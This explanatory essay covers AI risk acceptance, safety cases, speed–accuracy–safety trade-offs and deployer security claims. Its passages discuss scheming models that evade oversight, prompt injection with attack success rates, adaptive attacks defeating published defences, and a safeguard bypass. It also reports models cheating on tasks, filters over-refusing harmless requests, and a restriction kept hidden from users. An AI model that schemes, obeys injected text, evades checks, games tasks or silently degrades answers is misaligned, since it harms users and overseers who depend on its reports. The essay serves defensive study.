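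The benefit is easy to exaggerate because the company that estimates it usually profits from it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that providers have an interest in settling doubts in favour of lower costs, and they propose resolving uncertainty in favour of caution. They also attribute Google's announcement in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to take to competition from OpenAI. A rival's product launch is not evidence that Google had been too cautious before, though they concede that it may have been.

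Fairness raises the distinction between acceptance and acceptability, which van Lier and colleagues take from a 2017 paper by Taebi. Acceptance is whether people put up with something, and acceptability is whether they should have to. A market, or even a majority, may accept a technology because the people it harms lack information or alternatives. Many of the retailer's customers don't know that a machine handles their claims, so their continued custom is weak evidence that they consider its errors acceptable. Similarly, a manager's signature on a risk acceptance shows that the manager accepted the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is acceptable.

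Van Lier and colleagues require that an organisation be able to justify its decision publicly, but people may disagree about whether it has done so. They also argue that engineers cannot fully align robots with human values, partly because it is unclear who has the authority to choose those values. It is equally unclear who has the authority to say that a risk is justified. Without settling that question, the retailer could still check whether wrong refusals fall on one group of customers, make appeals easy, and ask a consumer organisation to comment before it decides. Draft prEN 18228 includes such organisations among the "proxies" who can represent affected people.

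### Small risks that add up

Article 9 requires a judgment on the overall risk as well as on each hazard, and draft prEN 18228 has a separate process for setting the overall criteria. Both judgments are necessary because a system's overall risk can be unacceptable even if each individual risk is acceptable. Suppose a system has 20 independent hazards, each with a 1% chance of causing serious harm in a year, and its provider accepts any risk of 1% or less. The chance that at least one of them causes serious harm is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If all 20 have the same cause, the chance could be as low as 1%, but then all 20 harms might happen at once.

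A limit on single hazards also gives teams a reason to split them. A team could divide a 3% risk into separate entries for website orders, shop purchases and gifts, each with a 1% risk, and every entry would pass. Several small risks may also fall on the same people. A customer who writes in broken English might be more likely to get a wrong refusal, to misunderstand the appeal process and to give up, even though each problem might look minor to the person responsible for it.

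The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies a similar approach to the most capable models. Signing it is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. For each risk, a provider normally defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. For example, a model might reach a tier if it could guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The provider then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If not, it must reduce the risk before going ahead.

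The provider also has to leave a safety margin, so it can't treat a model just below a dangerous tier as safe. The margin must allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, testers missing some of its capabilities, and users getting around the safeguards. The code does not set the size of the margin or where the tiers begin, so two providers could both follow it and reach different decisions about equally capable models.

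### Safety cases and unresolved doubts

A safety case sets out, step by step, why a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting, and gives the evidence for each step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the method's formal beginning to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. The method has since spread to aviation, cars and healthcare.

A small safety case for the refund assistant might begin with the claim that it wrongly refuses no more than one request in 1,000. The evidence could be an audit of past refusals. The retailer would also need an argument connecting the audit to the claim, such as a reason to think that next year's requests will resemble the audited ones. A reviewer would then look for "defeaters", which are doubts that could overturn the conclusion, for example that the audit covered only messages in English.

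Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers sometimes leave out the argument connecting evidence to a claim. One published example links evidence directly to the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is sufficient. They also object that developers tend to write the safety case after the model is finished. Aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the evidence. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a formal approval of what the company had already decided to do.

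Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined in detail Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this. DeepMind used tests to argue that Gemini did not have both.

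The six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. They doubted that severe harm requires so much stealth, because people under ordinary oversight have caused it with none. The CrowdStrike outage cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. CrowdStrike is the better example, since the reviewers' definition of severe harm starts at $1 billion. Both were accidents, and a model planning sabotage might have to hide its intentions for longer, but they show that a single change can be enough once it gets past the normal checks.

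The reviewers also found that the tests supported a narrower conclusion than DeepMind had drawn. The results were moderate evidence that Gemini did not reliably show these abilities in DeepMind's own tests, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use.

DeepMind listed several doubts about its own argument and called them important, but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers assumed this meant that DeepMind considered the doubts acceptable residual risks, but DeepMind had not estimated those risks or explained why they were acceptable. The reviewers concluded that, with the doubts unresolved, nobody could assess the residual risk or how much confidence the case deserved, so the residual risks "cannot be accepted".

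The reviewers do allow a doubt to remain if someone has assessed the risk it creates, told the people who need to know and accepted it. They object to accepting a risk that nobody has assessed. They also held the safety case to the standard for a release decision, although they had little contact with DeepMind and it was unclear whether the company had used the case for such a decision or published it purely as research. Their criticism of the argument holds either way, but it doesn't show that DeepMind relied on a bad safety case to release Gemini.

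### Who should sign, and what should reopen the decision

In safety engineering, as Feakins and colleagues describe it, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept a residual risk or spend more on reducing it. The owner needs the authority to stop the system, because otherwise the only choice is to accept the risk, and shouldn't gain from the harm. The retailer's finance director can reasonably accept the risk of false refunds, because the company loses its own money. The head of customer service would be a better owner than the finance director for the risk of wrong refusals, because those improve the company's accounts. A risk that could expose 400,000 home addresses should go to the board.

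The EU's code divides the work among more people. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At the retailer, the board could oversee the risks, a named executive could own them and sign the record, analysts could monitor the assistant, and someone outside the project could check the evidence. A small shop couldn't fill all these roles, but it could at least have one person sign the record and another check the evidence. The signed record should state which test the owner applied, which doubts remain and who disagreed.

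The register already lists changes to the system that would void an entry, but an acceptance may also need to be reopened when the system hasn't changed. If the cost of the partial review fell from $90,000 to $50,000, it would pass even the comparison of cost with benefit, and the retailer would have no good reason to keep refusing it. The retailer might start selling in a country whose language the assistant handles badly, which would change who bears the risk. Complaints and near misses can show that the original estimate was wrong, and Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate risks that emerge from monitoring after a system is on the market.

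Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend stating in advance what behaviour would invalidate a safety case. This is especially important for AI developers because some of the abilities that would undermine DeepMind's argument also make a model more useful, and developers are working to improve them. A threshold is much harder to agree on after a bad result, so the retailer could write into its acceptance that the decision lapses if a monthly check finds more than 60 wrong refusals, about a twelfth of its yearly limit.

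## Disclosing trade-offs between speed, accuracy and safety

A signed risk acceptance shows that somebody decided to live with a risk, but often not what the organisation got in return, such as faster answers, a cheaper model or fewer false alarms. The people exposed to the risk can't judge the decision without knowing what the alternatives were.

### Telling a trade-off from a defect

A trade-off is a choice in which improving one measured property worsens another. A defect is a fault that someone could fix without worsening anything else that matters. A translation program that drops the last line of every document because of a programming mistake has a defect. If its owner turns off the final check so that documents come back in two seconds instead of ten, they are trading accuracy for speed. Nearly every fix takes some money or staff time, so the boundary depends on which properties the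 organisation counts, but a mistake that a programmer could correct in an afternoon is still a defect.

Organisations have a reason to blur the difference, because "we balanced speed against accuracy" sounds more responsible than "we didn't notice". Showing that a trade-off is real takes three steps:

1. Measure several settings on the same tasks, for every property that matters.
2. Discard any setting that another one beats on every property.
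3. State which of the remaining settings the organisation chose, who chose it and who bears the cost.

The settings left after the second step are called the Pareto frontier. Moving from one of them to another always makes something worse.

Leaving a property out of a comparison can change which options seem worth keeping. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the independent AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the older GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. On score and cost alone, there would be no reason to keep using GPT-6 Astra. But Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that, at maximum effort, Sol guessed on 55% of the questions it could not answer correctly, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra. A company that wants to limit guessing would therefore keep the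 older model as an option.

The third step matters most to outsiders because they can sometimes repeat the measurements but can't find out why a company preferred one setting. Barrett and colleagues recommend that organisations document the options they considered and their reasons for choosing among them, and publish much of that record.

### More computation and smaller models

A language model can often answer better if it writes out more reasoning first, and companies sell this as an "effort" setting. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an average cost of $0.82 per task for GPT-6 Astra at low effort and $3.26 at maximum effort, with a higher score at each more expensive setting. More reasoning also takes longer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises a fast mode that reduces some of this delay by generating text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price.

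Smaller models are usually cheaper and less accurate. Companies rarely publish the size of their models, so price is used as a rough guide. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per word as the larger GPT-6.2 Astra and scored about five points lower on Artificial Analysis's index.

Sol, the cheaper model, may also be slightly less safe than Astra. On Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes one company's safety tests, attacks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded in 2.3% of attempts on Sol and 1.4% on Astra. Sol also cheated on 1.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 0.8% for Astra. These differences are small and chance may explain some of them, but customers who choose the cheaper model should not assume that they are giving up only accuracy.

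Compressing a model by storing its parameters less precisely can also save money. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 2,000 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, but only 500 at four bits. Willison (2025) quotes the developer Awni Hannun, who ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking on two desktop computers with "no loss in quality". Its makers had trained it to work at four bits, so Hannun was running it in its original format and did not compare it with an uncompressed version. An organisation that compresses a model itself would need to test both versions on its own tasks.

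### Safety filters and wrongly refused requests

A safety filter estimates how likely a request is to be harmful and blocks it above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests blocked by even an accurate filter will be harmless. For example, if 100 requests in a million are harmful, a filter that catches 99% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

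Anthropic was unusually open about this choice when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model's filters pass blocked requests to a less capable model, so users usually get a weaker answer instead of none. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it had tuned the filters conservatively to release the model quickly, and that they would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it explained that the filters include a deliberate "safety margin", which blocks requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

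The 5% figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, and the blocks affected some users far more than others. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, so a biology student would have run into the filter constantly and an accountant hardly ever.

Days after the launch, the US government restricted access to the model because Amazon researchers had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic withdrew the model and brought it back on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but Anthropic didn't give a figure for this, so programmers reading the announcement could not tell how often it would interrupt ordinary work.

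In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology filter and retrained it, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). If the new filter catches as many harmful requests as the old one did, most of the earlier fallbacks came from the old filter's imprecision and weren't needed for safety. Anthropic checked that the new filter still "generally" triggers on harmful and ambiguous research questions, but did not publish how many it misses. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the reduction came from a better filter and how much from accepting more risk.

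The company defends the crude filter by saying that a better one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. That choice was also a trade-off between releasing the model early for most users and making it useful for biologists.

Anthropic was less open about another restriction. Fable 5 limited its help with developing advanced language models, at first without telling users when it did so. The company estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it made the restriction visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Hiding a restriction makes it harder to get around, but a researcher who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may draw false conclusions from it. The small share of traffic affected doesn't make this less of a problem for that researcher.

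### One model with two sets of safeguards

A company can also sell two versions of the same model that make different trade-offs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Mythos has fewer restrictions in those fields, and organisations have to apply for access.

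Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks, which suggests that the safeguards reduce performance only slightly in that kind of work. They probably reduce it much more in the fields they cover, but Anthropic's comparison gives only Mythos's scores in those fields, which were 76.3% and 89.6% on two cybersecurity tests and 85.1% on a protein design test. A Fable customer who asks about those subjects may get an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology, and the comparison doesn't show how much worse that answer would be.

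A score for Fable can therefore describe more than one model. Artificial Analysis makes this visible by labeling its Fable results "Default Fallback". Developers who build on Fable have to configure the fallback themselves, so two companies that use it could offer customers different systems under the same name.

The safeguards mainly protect people whom an attacker might otherwise harm. Legitimate biologists and security teams bear much of the burden, because they have to apply for access or accept weaker answers. Users also give up some privacy, since Anthropic by default keeps data from Fable for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

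### Human approval and the Uber crash

Human approval usually makes a system slower. Suppose a clinic's AI assistant drafts 600 replies a day to patients, and a nurse needs two minutes to check each one, or 20 hours in total. In an eight-hour shift, one nurse could check 240 replies and leave 360 patients waiting, or spend 48 seconds on each of the 600 and probably miss more mistakes. A disclosure that mentions only "human review" leaves out which option the clinic chose.

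A person supervising a self-driving car has far less time to intervene. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

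Uber had installed its own driving system in a Volvo that came with automatic emergency braking. Volvo's collision-avoidance systems were not active during the crash, according to the board's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Uber's system did not make emergency stops either. The company told investigators that it had disabled them while the computer was driving "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to the broadcaster KQED's report on the board's preliminary findings. Uber relied on the human operator to intervene.

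The car detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact, and the system determined that an emergency stop was necessary 1.3 seconds before impact (KQED). A feature named "action suppression" then held back any planned braking for one second, as IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes. Uber's engineers had added it to prevent extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. The operator began to brake only after the car hit her.

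According to the preliminary findings, the system was not designed to warn the operator, but IEEE Spectrum reports that it did so as it handed back control. Even with a warning, the operator would have had about a second to react.

Uber had a real problem to solve, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash behind it. But the company reduced false alarms by giving a person a task that few people could perform. The preliminary findings also record no faults in the self-driving system. An honest disclosure before the tests might have read:

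> While the car drives itself, it will not brake hard during the first second after it detects an emergency, and Volvo's automatic braking is off. We chose this to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. The operator must brake instead and may have only a second to do so. If the operator is late, pedestrians and other road users may die.

It should also have included how often the car would brake needlessly without the suppression, and how quickly operators react after hours of uneventful driving. A car travelling at 40 miles an hour covers 18 metres in a second. An official who saw those figures together might well have refused permission for the tests, or at least required a second operator.

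### Answering more questions or guessing less

A model that always attempts an answer will get some questions right that a more cautious model would decline, but it will also give more false answers. Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the test's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. At a rate of 50%, half of those responses are wrong answers and the rest are partial answers or refusals.

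The rates varied widely in autumn 2026:

| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The effort setting belongs in the table because extra computation evidently doesn't always reduce guessing. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed more at high effort than at medium.

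The guessing rate does not show how many false answers a user will see, because a model that knows more has fewer chances to guess. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores refusals (Artificial Analysis (2025)). Its figures imply roughly the following results for every 100 questions:

| Model and effort | Right | Wrong |
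|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 2 |

Fable 5.2 gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than Opus 5.5, although its guessing rate is higher, at about 57%. Someone who chose between them by guessing rate alone would pick Opus, the worse model. Fable and the two Gemini models remain on the frontier.

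Choosing among those three depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable gives 21 more right answers than Carbon and seven more wrong ones, so it is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than three times as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be true for planning a pub quiz, but probably not for checking the dose of a medicine. The net score gives right and wrong answers equal weight, and a deployer should consider its own users before adopting that weighting.

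### What a declared accuracy figure omits

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, one of the Act's postponed duties, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. In the instructions for use, providers must declare that level and the metrics they used. Article 13 governs the rest of the instructions.

A single accuracy figure can meet a requirement like this and still be of little use to a buyer. Suppose a university is considering two programs that detect cheating in exams, a use that the Act treats as high-risk. Of its 10,000 students, 100 cheat. One program never flags anybody, so it misses all 100 cheaters. The other misses 10 cheaters and wrongly flags 90 honest students. Both make 100 mistakes and are 99% accurate. The university needs to know how many mistakes of each kind to expect, because a missed cheater and a false accusation harm different people.

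An overall figure can also hide poor results for one group, such as students whose disabilities make them look away from the screen. The figure depends on the test, too. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a guessing rate of 15% for that model at high effort. A month later, the same model at the same effort had a rate of 4% on a new version of the test, from which the firm had removed questions that had become too easy. A declared figure should therefore include the test version and date.

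Article 15 refers to "levels" and "metrics" in the plural, so a provider could report each kind of error separately. The article does not require the provider to list the settings it rejected. A buyer would learn how accurate the system is, but not whether a slower setting would have been more accurate.

### A disclosure for the refund assistant

The retailer's daily cap of $50,000 limits what a thief could take, but it also blocks genuine refunds on busy days. Suppose the assistant pays refunds on about 450 of the 2,000 requests it gets on an ordinary day, at an average of $80, or $36,000 in total. On 30 days a year, mostly after Christmas and the big sales, customers are owed about $62,000. The assistant reaches the cap after 625 refunds, and the other 150 customers wait until staff can pay them by hand on the next working day. Over a year, 4,500 customers receive a total of $360,000 late.

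The retailer also looked at a cap of $80,000, which would have covered even its busiest day. It would have delayed nobody, but a thief who went unnoticed for three days could have taken $90,000 more. A notice for customers might read:

> **Refunds can take longer on busy days.** Our automated assistant can pay out only a limited amount each day, to limit how much a criminal could steal by tricking it. Last year the assistant reached that limit on 30 days, and about 4,500 customers waited between one and four days for money we owed them. A higher limit would have prevented these delays but exposed us to larger thefts. Our finance director chose the current limit and will review it in March. If you can't wait, you can call us and a member of staff will pay you the same day.

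In the notice, the retailer admits that the limit protects the retailer while customers bear the delay. Many companies would prefer to write that the limit is "for your security", which would be misleading because the money at risk belongs to the retailer. The offer of payment by phone moves some of the burden back to the retailer, but only if enough staff answer the phone in the week after Christmas.

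The notice leaves out the size of the cap because a thief who knew it could plan around it. Barrett and colleagues accept that organisations may keep security weaknesses out of public documents if auditors and similar parties can see them. The retailer's internal record should therefore include both caps, how many customers each would delay, and the most a thief could take under each.

### When safety and performance improve together

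Several of the results above fit the argument that making an AI system safer must make it less useful. Gemini 4 Argon had a low guessing rate in September, but its accuracy was five points below that of Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Fable 5's new cybersecurity filter interrupted more programmers doing honest work.

Safety and performance do not always conflict. GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate at maximum effort was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy rose by four points (Artificial Analysis). Speed and accuracy can also improve together. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer use in about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% in about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a task on Artificial Analysis's index cost about 60% more with Astra.

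More capable models are not automatically safer. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher overall than GPT-6 Astra, but its guessing rate rose from 50% to 59%. Artificial Analysis rates Google's Gemini 4 Neon as more capable than GPT-6.2 Sol, but in Gray Swan's tests, attacks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time on Neon, more than twice the rate on Sol. Those tests don't count wrongly refused requests, so some of the safer models may have done well partly because they refuse too much.

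People who say that speed, accuracy and safety conflict and people who say they can improve together may both be right, because they are often comparing different options. Once an organisation has discarded every setting that offers no advantage over another, choosing among the rest means giving up some of one quality to gain more of another. A new option, such as a better model or a retrained filter, can improve several qualities at once. A company that reports a trade-off should therefore date its measurements and check whether a newer option has made the trade-off unnecessary.

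The retailer might find such an option for its refunds. If the payment system could refund only the card used for the original purchase, and never more than the purchase price, most thieves would have little to gain. The retailer could then raise the cap enough to pay everyone on time after Christmas. It would first have to finish adding shop purchases to its database, because until then the payment system can't match them to a card.

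## Why security claims should stop at what the deployer controls

The retailer's notice about late refunds describes a limit on its own payment system. "Our assistant is secure" would cover much more, including a language model that another company trained and messages that strangers write. One argument against making such a claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A security claim is a promise about outcomes, such as "nobody will steal your address".
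2. Those outcomes depend on the model's weights (the numbers set by its training), the provider's updates, content from outside and the behaviour of users.
3. A deployer can vouch only for what it can inspect, test and maintain.
4. A deployer's security claims should therefore name its own controls and the conditions under which they work.

The first premise is true of many claims but not all. "We encrypt our backups" describes a measure, although customers may take it to mean that nobody can steal their data. The word "promise" is also ambiguous. The argument applies only to promises that something will or won't happen. A company can promise to put things right without predicting anything, as a fire insurer does when it promises to pay if your house burns down.

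The second premise is right about most outcomes. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* points out that an attacker can exploit even a well-trained model through a tool with too many permissions or an exposed environment. But some outcomes hardly depend on the model. The payment server rejects a refund above $500 whatever the assistant requests. The retailer still depends on the other companies that made the server's hardware and much of its software, but the server's limit doesn't change when a customer rephrases a request.

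The third premise is too strict. A restaurant can vouch for its beef without raising cattle, because it has inspection records and a supplier it can question. The retailer can't inspect the model's weights, but it can run a thousand old refund requests through the model and count the mistakes. But the provider might change the model next week, and the results would no longer apply. A more accurate premise is that a deployer can vouch for something only as far as it has evidence and would find out about any change.

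A deployer also needs evidence for its claims about what it controls. The retailer controls its alert for unusual payments but has never tested it, so it has no basis for saying that the alert works.

A deployer can state plainly what its own tested controls do. For parts that other companies control, it can report evidence, with the source and date. It shouldn't promise outcomes that depend on parts it can neither test nor keep from changing.

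### Why prompt injection persists

Prompt injection is the clearest example of an outcome that a deployer can't promise to prevent. A language model receives its instructions and all other input as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The retailer's rules, the customer's message and the order history all reach the model in the same form. As David C explains, the model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. A developer can label the customer's message as data, but the label is also text, and the model may not give it the weight the developer intended.

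Databases had a problem that looks similar, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a web form and the database carries it out. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the input so that the database never treats the input as a command. David C says these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites. Language models have no equivalent of a parameterised query, and David C thinks they may never have one.

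David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because outsiders can trick it into misusing its powers and, in David C's view, engineers can only make the trick less likely to work and less harmful when it does. They can usually fix the same flaw in an ordinary program.

David C advises that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. The retailer's capped refunds may pass that test, but open access to its customer records probably doesn't. David C also warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. A filter that blocks known phrases, for example, is weak because attackers can reword a message endlessly.

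David C's view is an expert judgment, not a proof, and somebody may yet design a model that keeps instructions and data apart. Even then, the argument from control holds as long as the retailer can't confirm that its provider's model does this.

### What the defences achieve

Developers have made prompt injection attacks harder. *The Prompt Injection Problem*, a guide by manveerc, cites figures from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. When the model operated a computer with all its safeguards on, 8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 50% succeeded with unlimited attempts. In coding environments, the success rate was 0%.

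The guide attributes the difference between computer use and coding to the environment, not the model. The tests may also have used different attacks, but either way a deployer could not quote a single level of resistance for the model. A company that advertised "92% protection" based on the first figure would mislead its customers, because an attacker can try more than once.

A defence can also look stronger than it is if testers try only familiar attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. State of AI quotes Anthropic as acknowledging in April 2026 that no single line of defence can guarantee protection.

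Designs that don't rely on the model's judgment can offer firmer security guarantees. David C cites CaMeL, a system built by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) at Google and ETH Zurich. In CaMeL, one model plans the steps using only the user's request, and another model, which has no tools, reads the outside content. An ordinary program then checks each action against fixed rules. CaMeL completed 77% of test tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for a system with no defence. The guarantee covers only the system's actions, so a malicious document could still make the system write a misleading summary.

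OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a case in which a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and text in the code repository contains instructions to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. The company's rules block both changes. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but it has no authority to release harmful code on its own. The company could therefore claim that the agent can't release code without approval, but not that nobody can trick the agent.

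### How shared responsibility models divide the duties

Cloud companies faced a simpler version of this problem. According to SiliconANGLE, Amazon taught its customers that it would secure the cloud and they had to secure what they put in it. This is a shared responsibility model, which assigns each security duty to one of the parties supplying or using a system. AI systems need a more elaborate model because they involve more parties.

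The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, approved its version in May. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers:

- Business and usage: the deploying organisation's policies, legal duties and staff training.
- Information: the data that the system can reach.
- Application: the program built around the model, including its access controls.
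- Platform: the services that host and run the model.
- Model provider: the model itself, its training data and its documentation.

Each component is supposed to have exactly one accountable party. CoSAI gives the example of a prompt injection that makes a customer service chatbot expose personal data. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for isolating its customers' systems from one another. The application developer should have built access controls that kept the chatbot from reaching the data, and the deploying organisation should have decided which data the chatbot could use.

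The retailer built the refund assistant and also deploys it, so it has both of the last two roles. Applied to the assistant, the framework gives roughly this division:

| Part | Retailer's control | Accountable party | What the retailer can say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund limits and database permissions | Controlled | Retailer | What they block, once tested |
| The assistant's written instructions | Wording controlled, effect only influenced | Retailer | What they tell the model to do, but not that it will obey |
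| Timing of model updates | Influenced through the contract | Model provider | Which version it tested, and when |
| The model's weights and training | Uncontrolled | Model provider | What the provider reports |
| Customers' messages | Uncontrolled | Retailer | The most a malicious message could achieve |

An organisation can be accountable for something it doesn't control, as the last row shows. CoSAI makes the organisation that buys an AI service accountable for user input in every arrangement it covers. The retailer can't control what a thief writes, but only the retailer can decide what the assistant is able to do after reading the message.

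The retailer can ask for evidence about the parts it doesn't control. CoSAI's minimum for a model provider includes documentation of the model and its training data, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. A platform provider should supply an independent audit report and a summary of its security tests.

CoSAI's framework seems to break its own rule of one accountable party when an agent works with little supervision, because it shares accountability for the agent's behaviour between the agent platform and the application developer. Clear accountability matters most for these agents. CoSAI lists benefits such as faster vendor responses but gives no data to support them.

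The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, released a model specifically for agents in June. Its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) starts from an existing list of 247 control objectives, divided among five roles: the cloud provider, the model provider, the company that orchestrates the services, the application provider and the customer. It then maps the duties onto ten layers of an agent system. The Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026) lists these layers, which range from infrastructure to governance.

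The model also introduces an "Agent Owner", who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and can't delegate that accountability. If the refund assistant passed a task to a courier company's agent and that agent sent a parcel to a thief, the retailer, as the assistant's owner, would still be accountable for its part in the result. SiliconANGLE's analysts similarly argue that dividing duties by layer isn't enough for agents, because a chain of companies produces each decision. They want shared accountability for outcomes.

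### A break-in through a supplier

A company can depend on suppliers in ways unrelated to its AI model. In October 2026, AI agents run by the security startup Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that lets outsiders look for weaknesses and report them.

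The agents exploited ordinary tools for administration, sales, human resources and IT. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that they reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Neither company has named the suppliers. Cathedral argued in its draft report that weaknesses in everyday business software are enough to endanger even the most advanced organisations.

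Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said it had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the company's suppliers (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

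A Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), adds that the systems held some business contact details and basic account records. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to an absolute minimum.

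Both companies have an interest in their version of events, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the newspaper's request. He thought the researchers had found a serious problem, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better even though doing so is difficult (凤凰网).

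Anthropic could choose which tools to connect, limit what they could reach, monitor them and disconnect them, but it couldn't repair its suppliers' code. The break-in would have disproved a claim that "our internal data is secure". A claim that "our monitoring detects intrusions" would have been too broad, because the monitoring flagged only some of the activity. Even a claim that "nobody can reach our model weights through our business software" would need its own test, because Cathedral didn't reach the weights but the accounts of the break-in don't establish how hard it tried.

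Deployers may also have to wait for a supplier to fix a known flaw. The company Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic for connecting AI assistants to other systems. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that suppliers had fixed the five flaws Alt Security made public, but not many of those it reported privately. If the retailer used one of these products, it couldn't fix the flaw itself, but it could check whether its version was affected and, if necessary, switch off the connection.

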